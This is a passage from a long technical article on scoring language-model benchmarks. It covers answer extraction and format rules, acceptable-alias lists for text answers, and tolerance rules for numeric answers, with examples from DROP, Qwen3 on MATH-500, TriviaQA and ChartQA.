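In the autumn of 2023, Hugging Face added DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, to its Open LLM Leaderboard. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on token F1, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traces the low scores to two faults.

The first was in the handling of numbers. The grader split text at spaces, then rewrote each piece that was a number in a standard form, so the reference "10" became "10.0". Many models wrote "10", two line breaks and then "Passage:", because their prompt contained worked examples and they went on to invent the next one. The grader did not yet split at line breaks, so it treated "10" and "Passage" as a single piece and did not convert the number. A later step separated them, but the grader then compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match.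 A user reported an example from Mistral 7B in Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023).

The second fault was using a full stop as the stop token, the character at which the software ends a response. A model trying to write 12.25 was cut off at 12, and no model in the sample that Hugging Face examined got any decimal answer right. A good model that copied the format of the examples would also answer correctly and then continue with a new passage until its first full stop, and the extra words lowered its F1 score.

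Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break and rescored them. The new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other benchmarks, but this could not restore the missing decimals. A proper fix would have required rerunning more than half of the examples. The full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. These errors occurred even though the evaluation software closely followed DROP's official grading code.

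The same leaderboard had a similar problem with GSM8K, where the stop token was a colon. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

### The same Qwen3 responses under three graders

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a May 2026 blog post, rescored responses from two Qwen3 models and shows how much extraction and comparison each matter for newer models. It used eight responses to each problem, or 4,000 per model on MATH-500. The prompt asked for a last line with "Answer:" followed by the answer. But Qwen3's developers had trained the models to box their final answers, so the models often wrote only the boxed answer.

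The post gave the same responses to three graders:

- **Grader A** looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares the text after it with the reference, after some normalisation.
- **Grader B** does the same, but takes a boxed answer if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- **Grader C** is Math-Verify, which has its own extraction rules and checks symbolic equivalence.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The last two rows are for the same models after the further training described below.

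| Model and test | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500, after training | 84.97 | 85.70 | 93.00 |
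| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500, after training | 84.17 | 84.55 | 91.00 |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, reading boxed answers raised the score by 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify raised it by another 18.2. The ranking of models also depends on the grader. The 14B model is 16.5 points ahead under grader A but behind under the other two graders.

The post attributes the 18.2 points to symbolic equivalence, for example accepting 0.5 for 1/2. Some of the gain could come from extraction, though, because grader C changes that step too. The post also doesn't report a human check of the newly accepted answers. In one of its examples, the grader accepts $x^2 - 2x + 1$ for $(x-1)^2$, which would be wrong if the task were to factor the expression.

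All AIME answers are integers, so the change from B to C adds at most 3.3 points there, compared with 18 to 23 on MATH-500. But restricting the answer type does not ensure that a grader can find the answer in the response. Grader A still gives scores of 5% or less on AIME because it cannot find the integer.

The last two rows come from CRISP, a method that trains a model to imitate its own shorter responses. It shortened Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,050. The trained models also used less LaTeX and more often ended their responses with a plain "Answer:" line. The training therefore appears to raise Qwen3-8B's score by 66 points under grader A and 8 under B, but to lower it by 3 under C.

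The post recommends using one grader for the model before and after training. This is necessary but not sufficient, because each column in the table uses one grader and the columns still differ on whether training helped. The grader also has to handle both formats. Math-Verify missed many plain "Answer:" lines that contained a word, a letter or a fraction without LaTeX marks. The post's second pass for these lines raised the trained models' scores to about 96.2% (8B) and 96.5% (14B), and the original models' scores by at most 0.73 points. With both formats covered, training lowers the 8B model's score by less than a point and raises the 14B model's score by between 1 and 2 points.

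The second pass accepts a response if either the box or the "Answer:" line is right, so a response with a different answer in each place has two chances to be marked correct. Sending those responses to a human would be safer.

### Whether a format failure should cost marks

Grader A's 18.55% measures how often Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer in the requested form. Evaluators disagree about whether a mathematics score should depend on the answer's form.

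One view is that following the format is part of the task. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* says that success in its tests requires both a correct answer and basic instruction-following. UK AISI's policy of scoring a badly formatted answer as 0 has the same effect. The case for this view is that every model gets the same instruction, a fixed rule takes little effort to apply and produces the same result each time, and software that reads a model's output may fail if the format is wrong.

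The other view is that a format rule distorts the measurement of other abilities. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but think it should not affect scores for knowledge, reasoning or reading. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European model, favours measuring it with dedicated tests such as IFEval, at least when the format differences are as minor as bold type. In the report's comparison on the multiple-choice test MMLU, pattern-based grading ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, but human graders reversed the order.

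*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) shows how a format rule can favour models trained on the format. Strozzi trained small Qwen3.5 models on worked solutions that ended with an "ANSWER:" line, then tested them on 200 reasoning tasks, 167 of which required that line. When the prompt included a procedure for the task, a trained model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.5% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.0%. When a language model graded the same responses without requiring the line, Haiku scored 98.5% and the small model 91.5%.

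Strozzi's most striking result needs more caution. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored 0 out of 200 under the strict grader and about 84% under the tolerant one, but he generated new responses for the second score. Also, 33 of the 200 were free-form tasks that never required the line, so the missing line cannot explain every failure.

The dispute is partly about which instructions are part of the question. If a question requires a distance to the nearest ten kilometres, "392" is wrong because the precision is part of the question. Omitting a required box or marker doesn't change the answer, so a knowledge test has little reason to penalise it. A penalty is much easier to justify when the test represents a product whose output another program must read.

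Evaluators can score correctness and format separately rather than choosing between them. Suppose that of 100 responses, 70 are correct and in the right format, 15 are correct but in the wrong format, 10 are wrong but in the right format, and 5 are wrong in both ways. Accuracy is 85%, format compliance is 80%, and the strict score, which requires both, is 70%. Publishing all three lets readers use the one that suits their purpose. Readers can't work out accuracy from the other two scores, because dividing 70 by 80 gives 87.5%, which is the accuracy among correctly formatted responses only.

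Format compliance must be measured on the same responses that are graded for correctness. A separate test such as IFEval is a poor substitute, because a model can follow a format on one task and ignore it on another, as Llama-3 70B did with multiple choice and mathematics. Responses cut off before giving an answer need to be counted separately, since they are neither wrong answers nor format failures.

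The main drawback of separate scores is that someone has to build and test the tolerant grader. If the grader is a language model, it also adds its own errors. For a test of knowledge or reasoning, separate scores are usually still worthwhile, because the strict scores above were so far from the tolerant ones.

The format instruction itself may make a model answer worse, an effect that separate scoring cannot remove. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues compared prompts asking for a boxed answer with prompts asking for an "Answer:" line, this time without Qwen3's long reasoning. On MATH-500 and two years of AIME combined, Qwen3-32B scored about 76% with the box and 48.4% with the line. Counting correct boxed answers that the extractor had missed raised the second score only to 51.1%. They suggest that the instruction harmed the model's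 reasoning, but they also used a stricter text comparison for the "Answer:" prompts, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) avoided this problem on MATH-500 by using the same language model to grade the answers in every format. They asked ten models to write their whole response in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, which is much more demanding than asking for a marked last line. Across three reasoning tests, the six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average from the instruction alone. Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average, and the fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points.

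The open models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second step. For a short answer, requiring the format only on the last line should have a similar effect, since the model can finish its reasoning first. An evaluator can check this by running a sample of questions with and without the format instruction and grading both sets of responses with the same tolerant grader.

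## Listing the acceptable wordings of a text answer

Adding "Mark Twain" to the key fixes the Tom Sawyer question, but every question on a test needs such a list. The grader will still reject correct answers if a list is too short, and will accept wrong ones if it was written carelessly.

The Tom Sawyer problem occurs in real data with the names swapped. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) describes a clue from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in the SearchQA dataset. Contestants had to name the writer who expanded an article about his riverboat days into *Life on the Mississippi*. The reference answer is "Mark Twain", so most automatic graders would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong, although a contestant who gave that answer on the programme would have won the money.

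### Answer lines in quiz competitions

Organisers of quiz tournaments have dealt with this problem for decades, because players complain about bad rulings. Question writers put an answer line under each question to tell the moderator how to rule on likely responses. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger quote one from a physics question whose answer is "potential energy". The moderator should accept that phrase and any specific type, such as "gravitational potential energy". If the player says "energy", the moderator should prompt for a more specific answer. "Potential" alone gets neither credit nor a prompt, presumably because it names a different physical quantity.

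National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), a company that writes questions for school and college competitions, separates two kinds of alternative answer in its *Correctness Guidelines* (2025). The word "or" introduces a form that is completely equivalent to the main answer, while "accept" introduces one that is right only because of how the question is worded. A benchmark evaluator who makes the same distinction can copy the "or" forms to every question with the same answer, but has to reconsider the "accept" forms for each question.

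QBReader's *check answer*, a web service for quiz players, takes an answer line and a response and returns "accept", "reject" or "prompt". But most benchmarks give the model only one turn, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to accept or reject responses that would get a "prompt". Precise wording avoids most of these cases. According to Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, quiz style guides make writers state "month and year required" when they want both.

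Experienced quiz organisers disagree about some answer forms. NAQT generally accepts "Au" for gold, while ACF, which runs college tournaments, refuses chemical symbols unless the answer line permits them. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator has to pick one before scoring and apply it to every element in the test.

### Building a key entry

Listing the acceptable wordings starts with the type of answer, because each type varies in different ways. The table's examples for people, places and titles come from NAQT.

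| Type of answer | Forms to list | Near misses to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Surname alone, either name order, pen name, birth name, famous initials ("LBJ") | Given name alone; "John Adams" for John Quincy Adams |
| Place | Common and official names ("Zimbabwe", "Republic of Zimbabwe") | "Siam" in a question about Thai politics this century |
| Title | With or without a leading "The"; original title; published translations | "San Luis Rey" for *The Bridge of San Luis Rey* |
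| Date | Day and month in either order, month in full or abbreviated | Year alone when the question asks for the day |
| Phrase | Rewordings with the same meaning | "group B" for "group A" |
| Set | The members in any order, each in any of its own forms | A missing or extra member |

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts quiz rules for grading language models and gives two examples where the verdict depends on the type of answer. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", and "2021" has the same F1 against "Jan 20, 2021". Under the rules, "Joseph Biden" is correct because it is a familiar form of the name, but "2021" is incorrect because dates must be exact. Rejecting "2021" seems harsh, because the question was only when Biden became president.

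An answer that is a set needs an entry that lists the acceptable forms of each member separately. A set of three members with four acceptable forms each can be written in 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 384 ways, counting the six possible orders, but the separate lists contain only 12 forms. The grader can split the response at commas and "and", then compare each part with the lists.

The Tom Sawyer question asks for a person, so the next step is to collect names. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata are good for pen names, former names and nicknames, but they rarely list initials or reversed name order. Annotators know which forms people use. Language models can produce many variants quickly. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage method. They first ask a model to answer the question in its own words and keep the answer if it is correct. Then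 they ask the model to rephrase the stored answer, varying the length, word order and vocabulary. A model may mostly suggest forms it would write itself, so it is fairer to ask models from several developers.

A few lines of code can generate the variants that follow a pattern. The first name can be "Samuel", "Sam" or "S.", the middle name can be "Langhorne", "L." or absent, and the surname can come first or last. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 forms. Adding "Clemens", "Mark Twain", "Twain, Mark" and "Twain" brings the list to 22.

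The next step is to apply the grader's own normalisation to every form and remove the duplicates. This also reveals missing forms. The SQuAD script deletes full stops without putting a space in their place, so "S. L. Clemens" becomes "s l clemens" but "S.L. Clemens" becomes "sl clemens", and the answer key needs both.

The evaluator then removes any form that also fits a wrong answer. An alias list for Clemens might include "Josh", which he used to sign some early newspaper pieces, but a response of "Josh" would hardly show that the model knew who wrote the book. For multiple-choice questions, Janeiro and colleagues automate part of this step by deleting any generated variant that, after normalisation, is identical to a variant of another option. This check would still keep "energy" as a short form of "potential energy" unless "energy" was also a variant of "kinetic energy". An open question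 has no wrong options to compare with, so the evaluator has to think of plausible wrong answers first.

The entry ends with a list of near misses to refuse. ACF does not let players mix names from before and after a name change, so "Leslie Lynch Ford" is not an acceptable answer for Gerald Ford, who was born Leslie Lynch King. By the same rule, "Samuel Twain" and "Mark Clemens" go on the list.

This list of refusals changes nothing under exact match, which already rejects any form missing from the key. It matters when the comparison is looser, because a grader that searches the response for "Twain" will accept the singer Shania Twain, and one that searches for "Clemens" will accept the baseball player Roger Clemens. The list also gives a matcher examples of near misses to reject, and it stops a colleague from later adding a wrong form that looks acceptable.

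### When "Mark Twain" is wrong

Suppose the test also asks, "What was the real name of the author of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" The man and the reference string are the same, but the key has to be different.

| Form | Who wrote it? | What was the author's real name? |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Langhorne Clemens, and the 17 other combinations | accept | accept |
| Clemens | accept | accept, unless the question asks for the full name |
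| Mark Twain; Twain, Mark; Twain | accept | refuse |
| Samuel Twain; Mark Clemens | refuse | refuse |
| Samuel; Josh | refuse | refuse |
| Shania Twain; Roger Clemens | refuse | refuse |
| An American novelist | refuse | refuse |

Quiz organisers normally accept pen names. Under ACF's rules, "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are both right for the author of *Middlemarch*. But NAQT adds that the wording of a question can make a generally acceptable form wrong, for instance if it asks for a "regnal name". Similarly, "Mark Twain" is wrong if a question asks for the author's real name, because the question tests whether the model knows that "Mark Twain" was a pen name.

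Each question therefore needs its own alias list, because an evaluator who stores one list per person will misgrade answers to one of these two questions. The grader should also compare refused forms with the whole extracted answer rather than search for them inside it. For example, "Samuel Clemens, better known as Mark Twain" is a correct answer to the second question even though it contains a refused form.

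### What aliases add to a score

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much a longer list changes the scores on three question-answering datasets. They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and added every alias they found. "Sun Life Stadium", for example, gained "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Land Shark Stadium" and two others. For TriviaQA, they used Wikipedia aliases that the dataset's makers had already released.

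They then took a system that finds Wikipedia passages and copies an answer from them, and graded its answers by exact match against both the old and the new lists. For each dataset, they also read 50 answers whose grade had changed from wrong to right.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers that had aliases | 88% | 72% | 32% |
| Answers per question, before | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
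| Answers per question, after | 14.03 | 13.04 | 5.60 |
| Exact match, before | 49.9% | 34.9% | 18.9% |
| Exact match, after | 54.7% | 36.4% | 19.6% |
| Gain in points | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Changed verdicts that were right, out of 50 | 50 | 48 | 47 |

(The SQuAD scores are far below those of the systems that Bulian and colleagues tested because this system had to find the right passage itself.)

TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are named entities. Many SQuAD answers are phrases, and knowledge bases have no aliases for phrases. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger found a different kind of mismatch in SQuAD when they read 100 questions on which one system had beaten an earlier version of itself. They judged that the two answers were essentially identical in 56% of them. In another 7%, the answer key lacked a correct alternative.

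The source of the aliases also affects the score. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Si and colleagues found that Wikipedia's aliases raised the score by 4.8 points and Freebase's by 2.4, mainly because more of the answers matched a Wikipedia title. Google closed Freebase in 2016, so an evaluator today would start from Wikidata or Wikipedia.

Of the 150 changed verdicts, 145 were right, two were wrong, two were debatable and one belonged to a faulty question. This is strong evidence that most of the gain is real, although even 50 correct verdicts out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. In one debatable case, the question was "Who sang the song Tell Me Something Good?", the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan" and the system answered "Rufus". Chaka Khan was the singer in the band Rufus, and the three researchers disagreed about whether the answer would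 satisfy someone who had asked the question.

The longer list probably still rejected many correct answers, which reading the changed verdicts cannot reveal. For example, no knowledge base would list "around 930 BCE" as an alias of "about 930 BCE". Aliases added only 1.5 points to this system's score on Natural Questions, while human raters added 6 and 10 points to two EfficientQA systems with similar exact-match scores. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differ, but it suggests that aliases recover perhaps a quarter or less of the points lost when exact match rejects correct answers.

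### How aliases go wrong

Si and colleagues also used the longer lists to train the system, by treating any passage that contained an alias as one that contained the answer. They checked 50 of these added passages per dataset. One was wrong for Natural Questions, six for TriviaQA and 16 for SQuAD, and they sorted the errors into three kinds, with examples from SQuAD:

- **The alias names something else.** A question asked in which French city a torch relay started. The answer was Paris, and the alias was "France".
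- **The alias is fine but the passage is about something else.** The answer to a question about how many groups of organisms a study had reclassified was 3. The alias "III" matched a passage about a plant classification called APG III.
- **The question asks for one particular name.** A question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, "the people's club". The alias was "Everton F. C."

The first kind would make a grader accept a country as the name of a city. The second does little harm, since a model that answers "III" to that question means three. The third is the "Mark Twain" error, which accounted for 10 of SQuAD's 16 wrong passages. Si and colleagues suspect this happened because SQuAD's writers wrote questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. The first paragraph of an article often gives a person's other names, which are easy to ask about.

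About a third of the passages added for SQuAD were wrong, but only one of its 50 changed verdicts was. This is probably because a bad alias affects scoring only when a model gives it as an answer, and few systems would answer "Everton F. C." to a question that has just mentioned Everton. Another model might, and training on such an answer key is riskier than scoring with it. After training with the longer lists, exact match on SQuAD, measured against the original references, fell by 0.6 points.

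An evaluator can prevent most errors of the third kind by searching the questions for words such as "name", "nickname", "alias", "formerly", "abbreviation" and "stand for", and writing the answer keys for those questions by hand. Aliases that name a larger entity containing the answer, such as "France" for "Paris", also need checking. A knowledge base usually records each entry's type, so a program can flag a country listed as an answer when the question asks for a city.

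### Paraphrases and the gap between English and Spanish

An incomplete answer key is easiest to detect when two models are known to have the same knowledge. Janeiro and colleagues tried to create such a pair by training one model from scratch on 120 billion tokens of English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, at three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). They also gave each language its own tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, so that both models read about the same amount of text per token. If the two models know the same facts, a difference in their scores must come mostly from the test.

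Most of the study concerns multiple-choice tests in which the grader picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The study's method, ParaEval, gives each option several phrasings and keeps the most probable one, which reduced the gap between the languages. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the gap between the smallest models fell from 2.3 points with one phrasing per option to 0.5 with 13.

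They applied the same idea to tests where the model writes its own answer. Claude generated extra reference answers in each language, and the grader marked an answer correct if it exactly matched any of them. The table shows the English model's lead in percentage points.

| Test | Size | Original method | With more references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1B | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| Natural Questions | 3B | 1.22 | −0.59 |
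| Natural Questions | 8B | −0.58 | −0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 1B | 6.12 | 4.36 |
| TriviaQA | 3B | 8.87 | 6.60 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 6.12 | 2.20 |

The fall in the gap from 2.22 to 0.03 is the most impressive result, but the longer lists may not explain all of it. The new method also added five worked examples to the prompt, in the model's own language, where the original had none. Either the examples or the longer lists could have helped the Spanish model. Both 1B models also got fewer than one question in ten right, and the Spanish model's original score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point. At 8B, the gap on Natural Questions grew slightly, in favour of Spanish.

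On TriviaQA, 71% of the 1B gap remained. Part of it could be real, since translating the corpus may have lost some facts or garbled some names. But when three language models graded the answers, every TriviaQA gap fell below 2 points, so acceptable forms missing from the list probably explain most of the remaining gap.

According to Janeiro and colleagues, the extra reference answers that mattered most were local names and forms with or without an article. Both are easy to miss when translating an answer key from English. For instance, the film *Home Alone* is *Solo en casa* in Spain and *Mi pobre angelito* in much of Latin America, and a translator will normally write down only one. An evaluator who translates a benchmark should therefore look up names in the new language instead of translating the old list.

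### How fast the wordings multiply

A list of names stays short because a name has few parts. For a phrase or sentence, the number of forms is the product of the choices at each point where the wording can vary. If there are $n$ such points, with $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$ options that can combine freely, there are

$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

forms.

The language-learning company Duolingo grades translation exercises against lists of accepted answers that its translators write, and Duolingo (2020) published some of these lists for a research competition. The English question "is my explanation clear?" has 16 accepted Portuguese translations. They come from four choices with two options each: the article "a" or no article, "está" or "é" for "is", "explicação" or "explanação" for "explanation", and the subject before or after the verb.

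Duolingo also gave each translation a weight based on how often learners wrote it. The four most common translations have 63% of the total weight, so an answer key containing only those four would reject more than a third of learners' correct answers to a four-word question. The 4,000 Portuguese prompts released for training have an average of 132 accepted translations each, and the 2,500 Japanese prompts have 342. Even so, Duolingo describes the lists as comprehensive but not exhaustive.

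Some sentences have far more acceptable wordings. Duolingo's *Using AI to open up bottlenecks in course content creation* gives the example "Unfortunately, someone put my wool sweater in the dryer", which has over 6 billion accepted Chinese translations, about as many as 32 or 33 independent choices between two options would produce.

*HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) describes a way to store 6 billion sentences without typing each one out, as a network in which each path from start to finish is one translation. An annotator starts with short phrases and combines them into longer ones. For the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", she enters "prime minister", "prime-minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government" as one group. She then enters two patterns for the whole title, "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy", which gives 10 forms.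 The name can be "Silvio Berlusconi" or just "Berlusconi", and it can follow the title, with or without a comma, or come before it. These entries produce 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 translations of a six-word phrase.

Dreyer and Marcu had annotators build networks of English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. The annotators' combined networks for each sentence contained a median of 21 billion translations for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese. Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators per sentence, which takes 4 to 7.5 hours, so a benchmark of 1,000 sentences would need at least 4,000 hours of work.

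The networks were still incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu compared them with translations written independently by other people, and counted how many words an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the nearest path. The average was 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were minor, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or a different spelling of a name. Combining parts also created some bad sentences. Three English speakers read the paths closest to real translations, and for 10% of those paths, none of the three found the sentence fully grammatical.

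### Where a list can be complete

Listing works best for closed sets such as months, chemical elements and US states, because each member has only a few forms and an evaluator can write the list once and reuse it. It works almost as well for names of people, places and organisations, if the question asks for a name and the grader extracts only the name. If the response is a whole sentence, the number of forms multiplies again, even though the name inside it has only 22.

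Even experts can miss a correct technical term when they decide which answers to accept. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked for a fibre-optic instrument that surgeons use to look inside a patient, and the expected answer was "laparoscope". A contestant said "endoscope", a more general term, which was marked wrong until a panel of judges ruled that it was also correct. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger write that "no pre-defined set of answers is perfect". Tournaments have a procedure for disputes, and a benchmark needs one too, for correct forms that appear only after scoring has begun.

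When answers are phrases, a list catches the common wordings but misses many rarer ones. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, read 102 correct answers that exact match had rejected on a test of reasoning about short passages. The rejected answers included "12 noon" for "12 PM", "Mt. Everest" for "Mount Everest" and "wetland" for "wetlands area". Each variant is easy to add to a list, but an evaluator would have to foresee it, and explanations, reasons and descriptions have far more variants.

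Dreyer and Marcu's comparison with independent translations suggests a way to tell which kind of question one has. One can collect variants from some people and models, set aside the answers of others, check by hand which of those answers are correct, and count how many correct ones the list would reject. If 4 out of 200 correct answers are missing, the list is close to complete for similar writers. If 60 are missing, adding more forms is unlikely to be enough, and the list will be more useful as a set of examples for a matcher.

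## Accepting equal numbers and equal mathematical expressions

An evaluator doesn't have to list every acceptable form of a number, because a program can convert 0.5, 2/4 and 50% to the same value before comparing them. This works much better than listing phrases if the program reads the number correctly and the evaluator has decided how close an answer must be to the correct value.

### Reading numbers, units and dates

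In English, "1,234" means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four, but a German reader would read it as a little over 1.2. Some graders delete commas before converting a string to a number, which turns a German "1,5" into 15. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face library used to regrade the Open LLM Leaderboard, failed to read numbers such as "0,5" as decimals until version 0.6.2, according to Hugging Face's *Releases* page. A single comma must be a decimal comma if it follows a lone zero or if the number of digits after it is not three. Other cases, such as "1,234", are ambiguous unless the language of the question or an instruction about the format settles them.

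A percent sign changes the value of a number. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* converts "10%" to 0.1. If a question asks "What percentage?" and the reference is a bare 10, the grader may then reject a correct "10%" as a hundred times too small. It is safer to record in the answer key that the answer is a percentage, and to treat "10" and "10%" as equal for that question only. A grader that instead accepts the reference, a hundred times the reference and a hundredth of it would accept 50% when the right answer is 0.5%.

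Scale words need a similar conversion, so that "3.2 million", "3,200,000" and "3.2e6" become one number. *ChartAgent* (2025), a system for answering questions about charts, also changes "seven" to 7 before comparing answers. Some abbreviations are ambiguous, such as "m", which may stand for million or metres. "2e3" is ambiguous in STACK, a system for assessing students' mathematics online, because STACK also uses e for the constant 2.718. A program that reads "2e3" as 2 × e × 3 gets about 16.3 instead of 2,000.

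Graders can handle units by deleting or converting them. Math-Verify deletes them, so "10 cm" becomes 10. This works if every response uses the unit in the question. But if the reference is "10 cm", the grader accepts "10 m", which is a hundred times too long, and rejects "0.1 m", which is correct.

STACK keeps the number and the unit as separate parts of the answer. According to STACK's *Scientific Units*, the teacher decides how many significant figures to require, how accurate the number must be, and whether to convert compatible units or insist on the teacher's own. If the units differ and conversion is on, STACK converts both answers to base units, for example 12.1 km to 12,100 m, and compares the numbers again. With conversion off, it rejects 0 km/s when the teacher's answer is 0 m/s. Units are also case-sensitive, so a student who types "mhz" gets a choice of MHz or mHz, which differ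 by a factor of a billion. A benchmark can't offer the model that choice, so the answer key needs a rule for such cases.

Dates need different rules from numbers. A grader can convert "21 April 2025" and "April 21, 2025" to the same year, month and day. But "03/04/2025" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, and a grader cannot tell from the answer alone which is meant, so the question should ask for the month in words.

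### Absolute and relative tolerance

Two correct calculations often give slightly different decimals because people and programs round at different points. Expert TA's *Significant Figures & Numeric Answer Guidelines*, written for students using its physics homework system, illustrates this with the expression (22.75 × cos 19° − 8.5) / 17, which equals 0.7653. Rounding the cosine to 0.95 first gives 0.771, which is 0.8% too high, while rounding it to 0.9 gives 0.704, which is 8% too low. Expert TA accepts answers within 3% or correct to at least two significant figures, so it would accept 0.771 and reject 0.704.

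An evaluator can set this allowance in two ways. Let $a$ be the reference and $x$ the response. An absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$ accepts the response if

$$|x-a| \le \varepsilon,$$

and a relative tolerance $\tau$ accepts it if

$$|x-a| \le \tau\,|a|.$$

STACK's *Numerical answer tests* offer both absolute and relative tolerances, each 0.05 by default. The absolute default allows an error of 0.05 in the answer's unit, and the relative default allows an error of 5% of the reference, so neither suits every number.

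| Reference | Tolerance | Accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | absolute, 0.05 | −0.048 to 0.052 | Accepts 0, and 25 times the right value |
| 6,371.2 | absolute, 0.05 | 6,371.15 to 6,371.25 | Rejects 6,371, an error of 0.003% |
| 0 | relative, 5% | 0 only | Rejects 0.0000001, a typical rounding error |
| 40 people | relative, 5% | 38 to 42 | Accepts four wrong counts |
| The year 2010 | relative, 5% | 1909.5 to 2110.5 | Accepts 200 wrong years |

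A relative tolerance makes sense only if zero means "none" of the quantity. It doesn't work for calendar years because the calendar's starting point has nothing to do with the question. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem. A 5% tolerance allows an error of 1 degree if the answer key gives 20 °C, but almost 15 degrees if it gives the same temperature as 293.15 K.

For quantities that can be very large or close to zero, a grader can combine the two rules and accept the response if $|x-a| \le \max(\varepsilon, \tau|a|)$. The absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$ covers references near zero, but the evaluator has to choose it to suit the question. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) divides the error by the reference or by $10^{-8}$, whichever is larger. This prevents division by zero but hardly loosens the rule, because with a 5% tolerance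 and a reference of 0, the response can be off by only $5 \times 10^{-10}$.

Whole-number answers usually need no tolerance, and when they are large, even a small relative tolerance can make a grader accept wrong answers. A mathematics grader shared on Hugging Face by the user hjkim00 has a relative tolerance of 0.01%. According to a comment in its code, this setting significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems in which the usual small numbers are replaced with large ones. If the right answer is 7,654,321, the grader accepts any answer within about 765 of it, including many that result from arithmetic errors.

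### How a chart benchmark came to accept the wrong century

*ChartQA* (2022) is a benchmark of questions about charts. Its scoring rule, relaxed accuracy, comes from an earlier benchmark, PlotQA. The rule accepts a numeric answer within 5% of the reference and requires an exact match for everything else. Systems at the time first extracted a data table from the chart image, and the tolerance allowed for small errors in this step.

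It is reasonable to forgive a slightly misread bar, but the 5% tolerance also applies to years, because they are numbers. If the correct answer is 2010, the tolerance is 100.5 years, so any year from 1910 to 2110 is accepted. If a chart covers 2000 to 2020 and the question is when sales peaked, a model can answer with any year on the axis and be marked correct.

The tolerance is also too generous when values are printed on the chart. If a bar is labeled 47.3, the model only has to read the number, yet relaxed accuracy accepts anything from about 44.9 to 49.7. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *EvoChart*, point out that 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer under ChartQA's rule. They label every question in their own benchmark "Strict" or "Flex". The grader allows no error on Strict questions, which have a definite answer, such as a value printed in the chart.

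Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) later corrected their ChartQA rule in *ChartQAPro*, which requires an exact match for years but keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers. *SketchVL* (2026) gives the same rule to the language model that grades ChartQAPro answers, and also tells it to convert units where necessary. The answer key has to record which answers are years, because a program that identifies years by their digits would also require an exact match for 2,010 tonnes.

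The old rule is still in use. *ChartAgent* lists nine other chart benchmarks and models that apply a 5% tolerance, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* still used it for ChartQA in September 2026. Anyone comparing a new ChartQA score with an old one has to either keep the rule despite its faults or rescore both.

### Choosing the size of the tolerance

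The precision that a question asks for can supply the tolerance. An answer to $d$ decimal places may differ from the unrounded value by half a unit in the last place, so

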